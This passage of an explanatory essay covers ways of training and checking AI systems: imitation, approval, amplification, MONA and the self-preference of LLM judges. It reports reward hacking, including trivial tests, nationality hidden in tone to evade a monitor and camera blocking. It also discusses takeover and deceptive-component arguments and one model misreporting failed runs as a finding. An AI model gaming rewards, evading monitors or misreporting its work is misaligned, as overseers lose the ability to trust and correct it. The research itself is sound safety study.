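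Developers could also try to infer the human's goal from his behaviour and reward the robot for achieving it. This approach, inverse reinforcement learning, has trouble with the same example. A human who always stacks quickly gives no evidence about how much speed he would sacrifice for a more stable tower. Training can also exploit mistakes in the inferred goal, just as it can exploit mistakes in the human's approval.

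### Meeting halfway

Christiano's main fix for imitation is "meeting halfway", in which the human must still complete the task but tries to do it in a way that the discriminator will mistake for the machine's. In the block-stacking example, the human would notice that his speed distinguishes him from the robot and slow down to 10 seconds. The robot can then copy his successes, so its best imitation succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time.

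Arbital gives a similar example from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do, and the discriminator learns to classify any player who collects one as human. An AI trained to be classified as human may chase stars and score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. The human can inspect the discriminator, see that it identifies him by the stars, and stop collecting them. Developers then retrain the discriminator and repeat the process. If the discriminator is a simple weighted sum of features, he can see the problem directly in the weights, but this gets much harder with more complex models.

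Meeting halfway can only teach the machine to do things that both it and the human can do in the same way. If one can move only by walking and the other only by crawling, they have no shared way to move. Because the engineer can't compare several hundred bills at once and the AI can't walk the bridges, the approach they share might be a short calculation from a few public records, which could be worse than either of their own. Finding a shared approach can also be harder than doing the task, because the human has to understand the machine's abilities as well as the problem. AI tools could help the human find one. In the video game, for example, the human could direct an AI-controlled character with commands such as "move to point X", so that the character's detailed movements look like a machine's.

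### Imitating the reasons as well

Christiano also suggests that the system imitate the evaluator's reasons as well as his actions. His example is the board game Go, in which a player can sometimes capture stones by chasing them diagonally across the board, a pattern called a ladder. A stone far away can break the ladder. Good players see this in advance and don't play the ladder out, so a system trained only on their moves may take a long time to learn why the distant stone matters, which a written comment can explain directly.

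The town's engineer adds 15 per cent to his estimates to cover surprises. A system trained only on his totals might learn to add 15 per cent to everything. If it were also trained on the reasons in his notes, it could learn that the allowance is for damage he can't see, and that a new bridge may need less. Reasons also help the discriminator, which can reject an action if the explanation isn't one the human would give.

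In a more elaborate version, one system proposes an action and another looks for problems with it. Each tries to behave as a human would in its role. The discriminator sees the whole exchange, but nobody declares a winner. After training, developers use only the proposal.

None of this would help the block-stacking robot, because explaining its actions wouldn't make it stack faster. Requiring reasons also gives the system more to imitate, when imitation may already be harder than solving the original problem. A system might also learn to give the human's reasons while acting on different ones.

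### Consulting the evaluator occasionally

Whichever signal developers use, the evaluator can't review every decision. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a biased coin decides whether the system consults him or predicts his answer, and he may review only 0.001 per cent of decisions. If the system makes a million decisions a day, it consults him about ten times, so he can spend an hour on each. The system must not be able to predict which decisions he will review, or it could behave well only on those.

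Christiano would not reduce the share to zero, because the evaluator needs practice and the system needs examples of his judgement. If the system predicts him well, any failure is either a rare prediction error or a mistake he would have made himself. Poor predictions may lead to errors that he would have caught. Developers can sometimes test how well the system predicts him by recording the circumstances of past decisions, letting him think them over at length, and checking whether the system predicts his conclusions better than a person making the decision on the spot.

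Random consultation provides few examples of rare problems. Suppose one decision in a million would cause a kind of harm that the evaluator objects to. If he reviews one decision in 100,000, he will on average see the first such case after 100 billion decisions. Until then, the system has to infer his objection from other things it knows about him. In Christiano's example, a person asks others to be careful with some boxes, and a capable system could infer from this that he would object to dropping them. Developers can also have another AI system look for likely errors and send those cases to the evaluator along with the random ones.

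When Christiano combines this with meeting halfway, the human produces his own action before he sees the system's. This order protects him from anchoring, just as it protects the engineer who completes his own estimate before opening the AI's report.

### Should a model imitate an assisted evaluator or seek its approval?

A model that only copies its evaluator can't learn to do better than he does. Amplification is meant to raise that limit by giving him copies of the model as assistants. He splits a question into parts, the copies answer them, and he combines the answers. Developers then train the model on the assisted evaluator's behaviour or ratings, give him copies of the improved model and repeat the process.

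Suppose the model starts out as capable as one person and the evaluator always uses three copies. In the first round, the assisted evaluator can do the work of four people. If training passes all of that ability on to the model, each copy can then do the work of four, so in the next round the evaluator can do the work of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13. Two rounds later, the figure is 121. A model trained on its own majority answers gets no outside help.

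*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares amplification with other proposals on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether the training objective is the right one, and inner alignment is whether the trained model pursues it. The other two criteria are whether training the system takes a reasonable amount of resources compared with its rivals, and whether the finished system performs as well as they do.

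Hubinger prefers training the model to imitate the assisted evaluator, mainly because of outer alignment. We know that a perfect imitator would be equivalent to a large tree of people consulting one another, and he thinks such a tree has a good chance of being safe if the people in it follow careful instructions. If developers reward approval instead, every person in the tree consults models trained to get high ratings, and Hubinger thinks models can very likely game human approval. He doubts that developers could prevent this by asking people to answer first and then rate how close the model's answer is to theirs, because seeing the model's answer could still change how they think about the rating. He also expects imitation to benefit from general progress in language models, since it is a language modelling task.

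Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on amplification, moved from imitation to approval. A participant in an email discussion with Christiano, Hubinger and William Saunders later summarised their reasons. The main one was that the assisted evaluator may become too capable for the model to imitate, which is the block-stacking problem again. For example, an engineer with 120 assistants might write a detailed estimate for each of the town's bridges. A small model's closest imitation might have the right headings and tables but the wrong costs. If the engineer trained the model on his approval instead, he could reward it for a rough estimate that it can get right.

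Saunders added that approval is easier to test in experiments with people, partly because an imitation experiment needs many people to complete a task. He thought approval could also be safe, but said he had not yet given a full argument for this. The participant suggested that the assisted evaluator could simplify his work until the model can copy it, as a teacher does for a child. This is a form of meeting halfway, and it requires the evaluator to find out what the model can learn.

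Saunders also argued that the two versions are more alike than they seem. A person in the tree could search through possible answers for the one that the assisted evaluator would rate highest, and a model that imitates that person would give the same answer as one trained on approval. Others replied that this is no longer imitation in the usual sense. Hubinger would instruct people not to run such searches, but Saunders thought it could be hard to rule them out without making the system much less capable. He also worried that a long enough search would find an answer that fools the evaluator under either version. He hoped that the evaluator could check each new answer more thoroughly as the search continues.

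Hubinger's argument is most convincing when the model can imitate almost perfectly, and Christiano's when it can't. Saunders takes both arguments into account. He would prefer to use imitation for problems that people can solve by splitting them up without such a search, and approval only for the rest.

### How safe is imitation?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate people is very unlikely to take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, and a system that did both of these things would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

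Cohen and Hutter also reply to six arguments that imitation is dangerous. Most of these involve some part of the system taking over its behaviour for its own ends. Three of them are:

- **Choosing what to compute.** Predicting people well may require a component that decides what to think about next. This component has the goal of accurate prediction, and could achieve it better by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever had visible effects inside the computation, so it has no reason to model them as affecting the outside world.
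- **Planning.** A system that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might find that taking control is the best way to reach its goal. They reply that a planner only outputs a plan. Some other part of the system would have to carry it out, and imitation gives no reason for such a part to exist.
- **Deception.** A component with its own goal might imitate people during training so that it survives, and pursue its goal later. They reply that during training this component does nothing useful except approve the imitation. A constant "yes" would do this equally well, so further training should wear the component away. They put less weight on this reply than on some others because it depends on how the model is built.

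One critic objected online that no human has ever had the power to take total control, so we have no evidence of what someone would do with it. An accurate imitation of a person who suddenly gained that power might use it. The critic still thinks imitation is probably safe, because he doubts it would give an AI such power. His objection is more serious for amplification, since a system that works like a tree of thousands of people may have abilities no individual has had.

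The argument also doesn't cover systems that learn partly from rewards. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) notes that all the leading language models of the time were reinforcement learning agents that developers kept close to a purely predictive "base" model. They did this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, based on the KL divergence between the two models. The paper shows that this safeguard can fail, because the base model is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do.

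For example, suppose a trusted engineer would never invent a repair bill. If the penalty measured divergence from his actual behaviour, it would be infinite for an agent that invented one. But his past work can't prove that he never would, so a base model trained on it may give the action a probability of one in 1,000. If each unit of divergence from the base model subtracts one point, the penalty for always inventing the bill is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 points. An agent that earns 10 points of reward for the invented bill still comes out ahead. The paper proposes instead an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the trusted person would do. An exact version would need far too much computation, so developers would have to approximate it.

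### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Developers who use approval must decide how much it should depend on results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that rewarding only the final state of a long task leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained, so agents can find shortcuts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the rewards of all later steps. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) replaces those later rewards with the evaluator's forecast, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a trick that earns reward several steps later. The evaluator doesn't have to detect the trick, as long as he gives no extra credit to the step that prepares it.

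Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another LLM scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended on how many of the ten tests it passed.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write trivial tests. For one sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward, but the MONA agents did better on tests that the researchers had kept back. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in that ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the step in which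 the agent wrote the tests.

The MONA agent's good tests are harder to explain, since trivial tests can also be correct. Daniel Filan raised this with Lindner in their AXRP interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025). Lindner thought that the LLM scoring the tests probably also gave higher scores to comprehensive ones, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this a realistic model of a human evaluator who has a rough sense that repetitive tests are odd. The researchers didn't try a reward for correctness alone. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a trick, but the evaluator still needs at least a slight preference for good work.

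In the loan environment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

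The ordinary agent scored well above that. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whose applications were always supposed to fail, than for Welsh ones. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at about 0.4. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through its tone. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

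The last environment is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The intended solution would earn 0.90 if it took 10 moves, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes would earn 1.75 if it took 25. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera, but MONA agents didn't. An agent that always blocked the camera at the start stopped doing so after MONA training.

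### What the forecast may depend on

The results depend on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the result of that decision as the approval. The agent learned to sway the fixed model through the summary's tone, and nationality again influenced the decisions. A similar problem could arise if the evaluator asked a prediction market how well each summary would do. Traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and raise the price. The evaluator would then approve the summary without knowing why it was promising. The evaluator therefore has to judge whether a step makes sense to them, without using the step's actual or simulated results.

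Forecasts can be wrong even without such a leak. Filan described an objection by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, in which an AI writes the opening paragraph of a book. The evaluator imagines how the book will continue and likes what he imagines, without realising that the book would be propaganda for AI. His approval rewards a harmful plan, even though he never observed the result. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agent still has an incentive to make the evaluator expect good results from its current step.

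MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming environment, the agent could write code that simply listed the expected answer to each test, so the researchers penalized long code. They recommend making each step small enough for the evaluator to judge accurately.

Although MONA relies on the evaluator's foresight, it can produce a system that outperforms him. Suppose the engineer would begin an estimate with a site visit and achieve a result worth 6 points, but would achieve 8 if he started from the regional bills. An imitator would begin with the site visit, but a MONA agent would request the bills. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast for each step equals what the expert would go on to achieve, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as he does. This resembles an error comparison, since the evaluator uses his own approach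 to find a better first step and doesn't require the AI to take the step he would have taken.

### The cost of MONA

MONA agents will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than ordinary agents. In the loan environment this loss was desirable, because the extra reward came from using nationality. But MONA also discourages good strategies that the evaluator can't foresee, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and suggested better monitoring instead. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a few hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

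The agent can also perform badly if the forecasts are poor. When the researchers added random noise to the forecasts in the grid environment, agents that considered only one step solved the task less often. Letting the agents look further ahead improved their performance, but looking too far ahead brought back the camera trick. Even with a lot of noise, there was some intermediate number of steps at which the agents performed well without using the trick.

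In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal forecasts in the grid environment with learned ones. He trained one model to predict whether a step belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the camera trick, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. His best agent never used the trick, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. In the original researchers' published data, MONA with ideal forecasts produced the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time and never the trick, while ordinary training of a neural network produced the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent of the time and the trick 91.5 per cent.

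Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. He points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so his result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agents might learn either the task or the camera trick.

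## When the evaluator's own style becomes the standard

The engineer can start scoring for similarity without meaning to. Suppose he intends to compare errors, but when he opens the AI's report he looks for a list of defects. Every careful estimate he has written starts with one, and colleagues who left out the list had usually skipped the inspection too. The AI's report has no list, so it looks careless to him. His rule works for estimates made his way, but the AI's method doesn't require a list.

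An evaluator who treats his own style as the standard marks down good work done another way. He may also pass poor work that looks familiar, such as a report with a neat list of defects that nobody checked. If developers train an AI on his verdicts, it can learn to write such lists, which then stop being evidence of an inspection.

Researchers have studied this mostly in LLM judges, because they can find out what a judge would have done by having it answer the same question. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output or output like it.

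### Measuring self-preference

The obvious measure of a judge's bias, how often it prefers its own answer to a competitor's, can't separate bias from real superiority. A judge that writes the better answer 90 per cent of the time, and always picks the better answer, prefers its own 90 per cent of the time. A judge that writes the better answer only half the time reaches the same rate if it always picks its own answer when that answer is better and four-fifths of the time when it is worse.

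Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. If J judges score the same answer, and one of them wrote it, then:

*Answer Score Bias = own judge's score − (sum of the outside judges' scores) / (J − 1)*

If a model gives its own answer 4.5 out of 5 and the outside judges give it 4.0 on average, the bias is +0.5. All the judges scored the same text, so its quality cancels out.

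A judge's strictness affects its score bias, which is the score it gives its own answer minus the score outside judges give that answer. A harsh judge might give its own answer 3.5 and every competitor 2.5, while the outside judges give its answer 4.25. Its score bias is then −0.75, even though it ranked its own answer first. Ansari and colleagues therefore rely mainly on Answer Rank Bias, the average rank an answer gets from the outside judges minus the rank it gets from the judge that wrote it. An answer that outside judges rank fifth on average and its own judge ranks third has a rank bias of +2.

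The study used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to an online clinical platform. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The answers appeared in random order without the models' names.

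| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

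All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias. The other judges placed its answers at about 4.7 on average, slightly below the middle of the eight, while Sol placed them at about 1.7.

An answer that is already near the top can't rise much further, which also limits rank bias as a measure. The outside judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. We can't tell from this whether Opus is less biased than Sol or just had less room to show it.

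The outside judges could also be wrong. Ansari and colleagues had no completed physician ratings to compare with, and a model's high rating of its own answer might reflect a real clinical merit that the other judges miss. But the eight models can't all be right about their own answers. Eight answers ranked from one to eight have an average place of 4.5, while the judges gave their own answers an average place of about 3.4. That corresponds to an average win rate of 65 per cent, when it should be 50. One judge's win rate can't show whether that judge is biased, but the average over the full panel can show that some of the judges are.

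In a second experiment, the same models played a physician in 200 consultations with a simulated patient, and judged the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average rank bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62, with no clear trend. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations were the best of the eight models' after two turns and the worst after eight turns, and its win rate fell from 72.6 to 29.9 per cent. Its rank bias was positive throughout, but its win rate mostly followed the quality of its conversations.

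### Separating justified from unjustified preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an early study, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and others. When two models judged the same pair of summaries, one written by each, the probabilities they assigned to their own summaries added up to more than 1. Unbiased judges who agreed about quality would give probabilities that add up to exactly 1, so at least one of the two was favouring itself. The method can't identify which one, or how much of a model's preference for its own summary was justified by quality.

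Later researchers looked for an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposed the DBG score, which is the judge's score for its own answer minus a "gold" judgement of that answer's quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, and looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

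On the mathematics questions, when the strongest judges chose their own answers, they were right about 95 to 97 per cent of the time. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs, and only the other answer is right in the remaining four. If the judge always picks its own answer when it is right, and 86 per cent of the time when it is wrong, it picks its own answer about 99 times and is right in 97 per cent of them. The judge therefore misses most of its own mistakes, even though its preference for its own answers is nearly always justified.

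*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the 86 per cent is hard to interpret, because a judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer, and so may pick the wrong one whoever wrote it. The paper's control keeps the judge, the question and the better answer, but replaces the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer. If the judge picks its own inferior answer 60 per cent of the time and the other model's 50 per cent of the time, only the 10-point difference counts as self-preference.

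They applied this control to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half the results lost statistical significance. Some large models still showed a substantial bias. On the general-knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer 65.4 per cent of the time, 23.3 percentage points more often than it chose another model's wrong answer.

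The result reversed for the news summaries. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 chose its own weaker summary 49.2 per cent of the time, but it chose other models' weaker summaries 17.8 percentage points more often. This comparison uses only 59 summaries, and GPT-5 judged which were weaker. Still, it casts doubt on how much of the 2024 finding was self-preference.

The same concern applies to the weakest models in the medical study. A judge that often guesses will rank every answer closer to the middle. That moves bad answers up, so Qwen 3.8 27B could have raised its own answers by a third of a place without favouring them. Guessing can't explain the result for Sol, whose answers were already near the middle, or for Opus, whose answers would have moved down.

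Evidence from ordinary office work suggests that judges may undervalue human work in particular. In the 2024 experiments, all three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human, although their summaries may have been better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which people at the research group Epoch AI graded six models by hand on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but the models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch's standard reflects the taste of its staff, so this comparison isn't completely neutral either.

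### Recognition or familiarity

One proposed cause of self-preference is that a judge recognises its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90 per cent. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author, sometimes falsely. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary carried their own name.

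The medical study suggests that explicit recognition doesn't cause the bias. Ansari and colleagues hid the names from the judges and instructed them not to guess who had written what. When the researchers revealed the correct names for 200 questions, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15.

A judge might instead favour text that resembles what it would write. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that LLM judges rate texts with low perplexity more highly than people do. A text has low perplexity when the model assigns it high probability, as a model usually does with its own writing. On this account, the judge may also favour text by a person or another model that writes in the same way.

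If that is right, models from the same family should favour each other. Judges in the medical study ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say they can't separate this from each model's preference for its own answer, which the family average includes. But if each judge had favoured only its own answer, averaging in its sibling's answer should have roughly halved the effect, to about 0.6 places. The siblings therefore probably favoured each other as well.

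Experiments that change only an answer's style provide more direct evidence. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. In one test, the judge compared two correct answers, one of them clearer and more coherent. A typical model chose the clearer answer 99 per cent of the time. When that answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the figure fell to 42 per cent. The researchers treat tone as irrelevant, although an angry explanation of a sum may be harder to follow. Ordinary LLM judges from 2026 were less biased than these models across the tests.

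Poor work can also pass because it looks right. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. In the medical study itself, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, though some of the extra length may have been useful detail.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, gave judges a detailed rubric and had them score 50 good answers along with altered versions. GPT-4o gave the originals 9.12 out of 10 on average, padded versions 8.78 and versions with factual errors 4.00. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 lowered their scores even more for factual errors. However, the researchers had picked the originals for their high scores, so padding could not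 have raised those scores much.

Gao and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on high-scoring answers, either clean or altered with padding and similar stylistic changes. With 50 training examples, GPT-4o scored the model trained on clean answers higher, by 8.86 to 8.46. A second judge, JudgeLM, scored the model trained on altered answers slightly higher, by 8.57 to 8.51. The researchers conclude that the altered data harmed the model, but the two judges ranked the models in opposite order. Developers using only JudgeLM might have concluded that the changes helped.

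### Remedies for self-preference

Hiding the authors' names is the simplest precaution, but the medical study suggests that it does little. The rubric did little there either, since the average rank bias was 1.22 places in the main experiment and 1.26 when the judges ranked the answers to 100 questions without the five criteria. Ansari and colleagues also cite a study by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria. The engineer can't rely on a checklist if he judges each item by how he would have done the job.

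The evidence on asking judges to reason before they decide is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length chose them least often. Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control and got inconsistent results, and the self-preference of Qwen models seemed to increase. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a judge find the right answer, which reduces its mistakes about everyone's work, not especially its own.

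*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tries to reduce the bias by adjusting the model's internal activations while it judges. Choosing the adjustment requires examples of justified and unjustified self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues warn that if the examples mostly reflect uncertainty, such a method may correct the wrong thing.

The most direct remedy is to exclude each model's judgments of its own answers. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth of the eight, with an average rank of 4.30. Without self-judgments, its average becomes 4.67 and it drops to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5. Models from the same family probably favour each other's answers too, so excluding judgments within a family would be safer. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several families and reporting each judge's results separately, although judges from different families may still share errors.

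The town could similarly ask an engineer from another office to compare the two estimates. That engineer would have no pride of authorship in either one, but if he also starts every job with a list of defects, he would still be attached to that method.

### Proof graders with a reference solution

A grader who judges work against somebody else's solution can come to treat that solution's style as the standard. Mathematics is a good example because two valid proofs of the same theorem may share almost no steps. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, graders mark each proof out of 7 using a scheme that gives points for particular steps, and a proof that takes another route may not include those steps.

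*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tells LLM graders that the reference solution is not necessarily the only valid one, and that the marking scheme is "advisory guidance, not a script". It instructs them to map any different but valid method onto the scheme, and not to require the same order, lemmas (intermediate results) or technique. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses the same wording. Such instructions can't guarantee fair marking, though. LLM code reviewers have rejected correct programs for breaking requirements that nobody had set.

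Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, first tested grading without a reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 90 solutions to olympiad problems and a second set of solutions from an online competition archive, and the researchers compared its marks with human ones. Its marks tended to rise and fall with the human marks, but on the second set they were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.9 if every solution had been given the average human mark. Its marks were most generous for weak and half-finished proofs.

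Mahdavi and colleagues suggest a reason. To give fair partial credit, a grader has to know how much of the solution is left. A model that can solve the problem one way doesn't necessarily know how much is left in a solution that takes a different approach.

One remedy is to collect many correct solutions and group them by approach. The grader finds the group most similar to the proof, breaks that group's solution into its main ideas, divides the 7 points among them and then marks the proof. This produced closer agreement with human marks than grading in a single step. Students no longer lose points for using a known alternative to the official solution, but a new approach is still compared with the nearest old one.

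The grader also treats any contradiction between the proof and the reference as an error in the proof. In mathematics this is sound if the reference is correct, because two true statements can't contradict each other. The grader only has to avoid mistaking a difference for a contradiction. The engineer can't use the same rule, because his own estimate may be wrong.

These methods work only if someone has already solved the problem. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) presents a grader that needs both a marking scheme and a reference solution, and acknowledges that neither exists when a reviewer checks a new theorem. Writing a good marking scheme without a reference solution remains an open problem.

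Dropping the reference doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried several smaller or cheaper models as proof checkers and found them either too inaccurate or significantly biased in favour of certain models' proofs. It instead built its benchmark from problems with a checkable final answer.

### Human experts judging their own field

Human experts also judge work that resembles their own. Two large studies of grant reviewers reached apparently opposite results. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied nearly 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work.

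Close reviewers might favour an applicant because they are biased or because they know the work is good. To separate the two, Li used the fact that permanent and temporary members of NIH committees have similar qualifications, but permanent members have more influence. She compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. The committee then had similar knowledge of both applicants, but one applicant's close reviewers had more influence. That applicant was more likely to get funding, which is evidence of bias.

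Li also found that reviewers were better at telling strong applications from weak ones in their own area, as measured by the publications and citations that followed. Overall, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Excluding close reviewers could therefore lower the quality of the research the NIH funds.

A biased reviewer can still be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose a close reviewer scores every proposal in his own area 3 points too high, and his scores also vary randomly by about 5 points. A distant reviewer has no bias, but her scores vary by about 10. The close reviewer's mean squared error is 3² + 5² = 34, and the distant reviewer's is 100. If the committee can estimate the 3-point bias and subtract it, the close reviewer's error falls to 25. When all the proposals come from his area, the committee doesn't need to correct for the bias,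 because it raises every score equally.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found the opposite bias in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel proposals. The researchers attribute the pattern to the limits of how people evaluate new ideas, and argue that it doesn't fit reviewers protecting their private interests. An expert may see more of the ways a familiar kind of project can go wrong.

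The two studies measure closeness differently. Li looked at whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, while Boudreau and colleagues looked at how far the proposal's subject was from the reviewer's expertise. A reviewer could easily favour researchers whose work he builds on and still be hard on proposals in his own specialty. Li could also compare reviewers' decisions with later results, so her study is better evidence of whether close reviewers make good decisions.

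The engineer's bias could therefore run in either direction. He might trust an estimate because it starts from an inspection, or mark it down because he knows what inspectors overlook. Before he corrects for a bias, he has to find out which way he leans, for example by judging the same result attributed to two different methods.

### When style is a fair standard

Sometimes an evaluator is right to reject accurate work because of how someone did it. If an engineer prepares a town's budget using a method nobody else can follow, the town will struggle to update it when steel prices change, an auditor will struggle to trace the total, and nobody will be able to take over when the engineer retires. A software team may likewise turn down a working program because it depends on a tool that only the program's author understands.

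Several of the evaluations above build this into their standards. The rubric in the medical study includes how easy an answer is to verify. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* considers whether a solution contains a complete proof, because a correct final answer alone has limited value to mathematicians. In the financial tasks described earlier, experts who shared a rubric disagreed mainly about whether a model was easy to verify and maintain.

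*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of a house style. Epoch asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and showed it many earlier ones. The model produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. Readers have to understand the chart, so Epoch's designers can fairly demand simplicity. They would have a weaker case for rejecting a clear chart because they would have used different colours, although a consistent look also helps readers recognise Epoch's work.

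The same evaluation included a failure that has nothing to do with style. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text they can process or produce, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which is wrong by anyone's standard. A single score would combine this mistake with the cluttered chart, so an evaluator who cares about both should mark them separately.

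People can also call a method "hard to maintain" when they mean "not how I would do it". The engineer can test his objection by giving both files to two colleagues who will have to use the estimate, asking them to update the totals for a new steel price, and timing them. If the AI's method takes them 40 hours longer, at $100 an hour, each update costs the town an extra $4,000. If the bridges will cost about $5 million, cutting the typical error from 35 to 20 per cent reduces that error by $750,000. His objection would be valid, but the extra cost would be far too small to decide which method to use.

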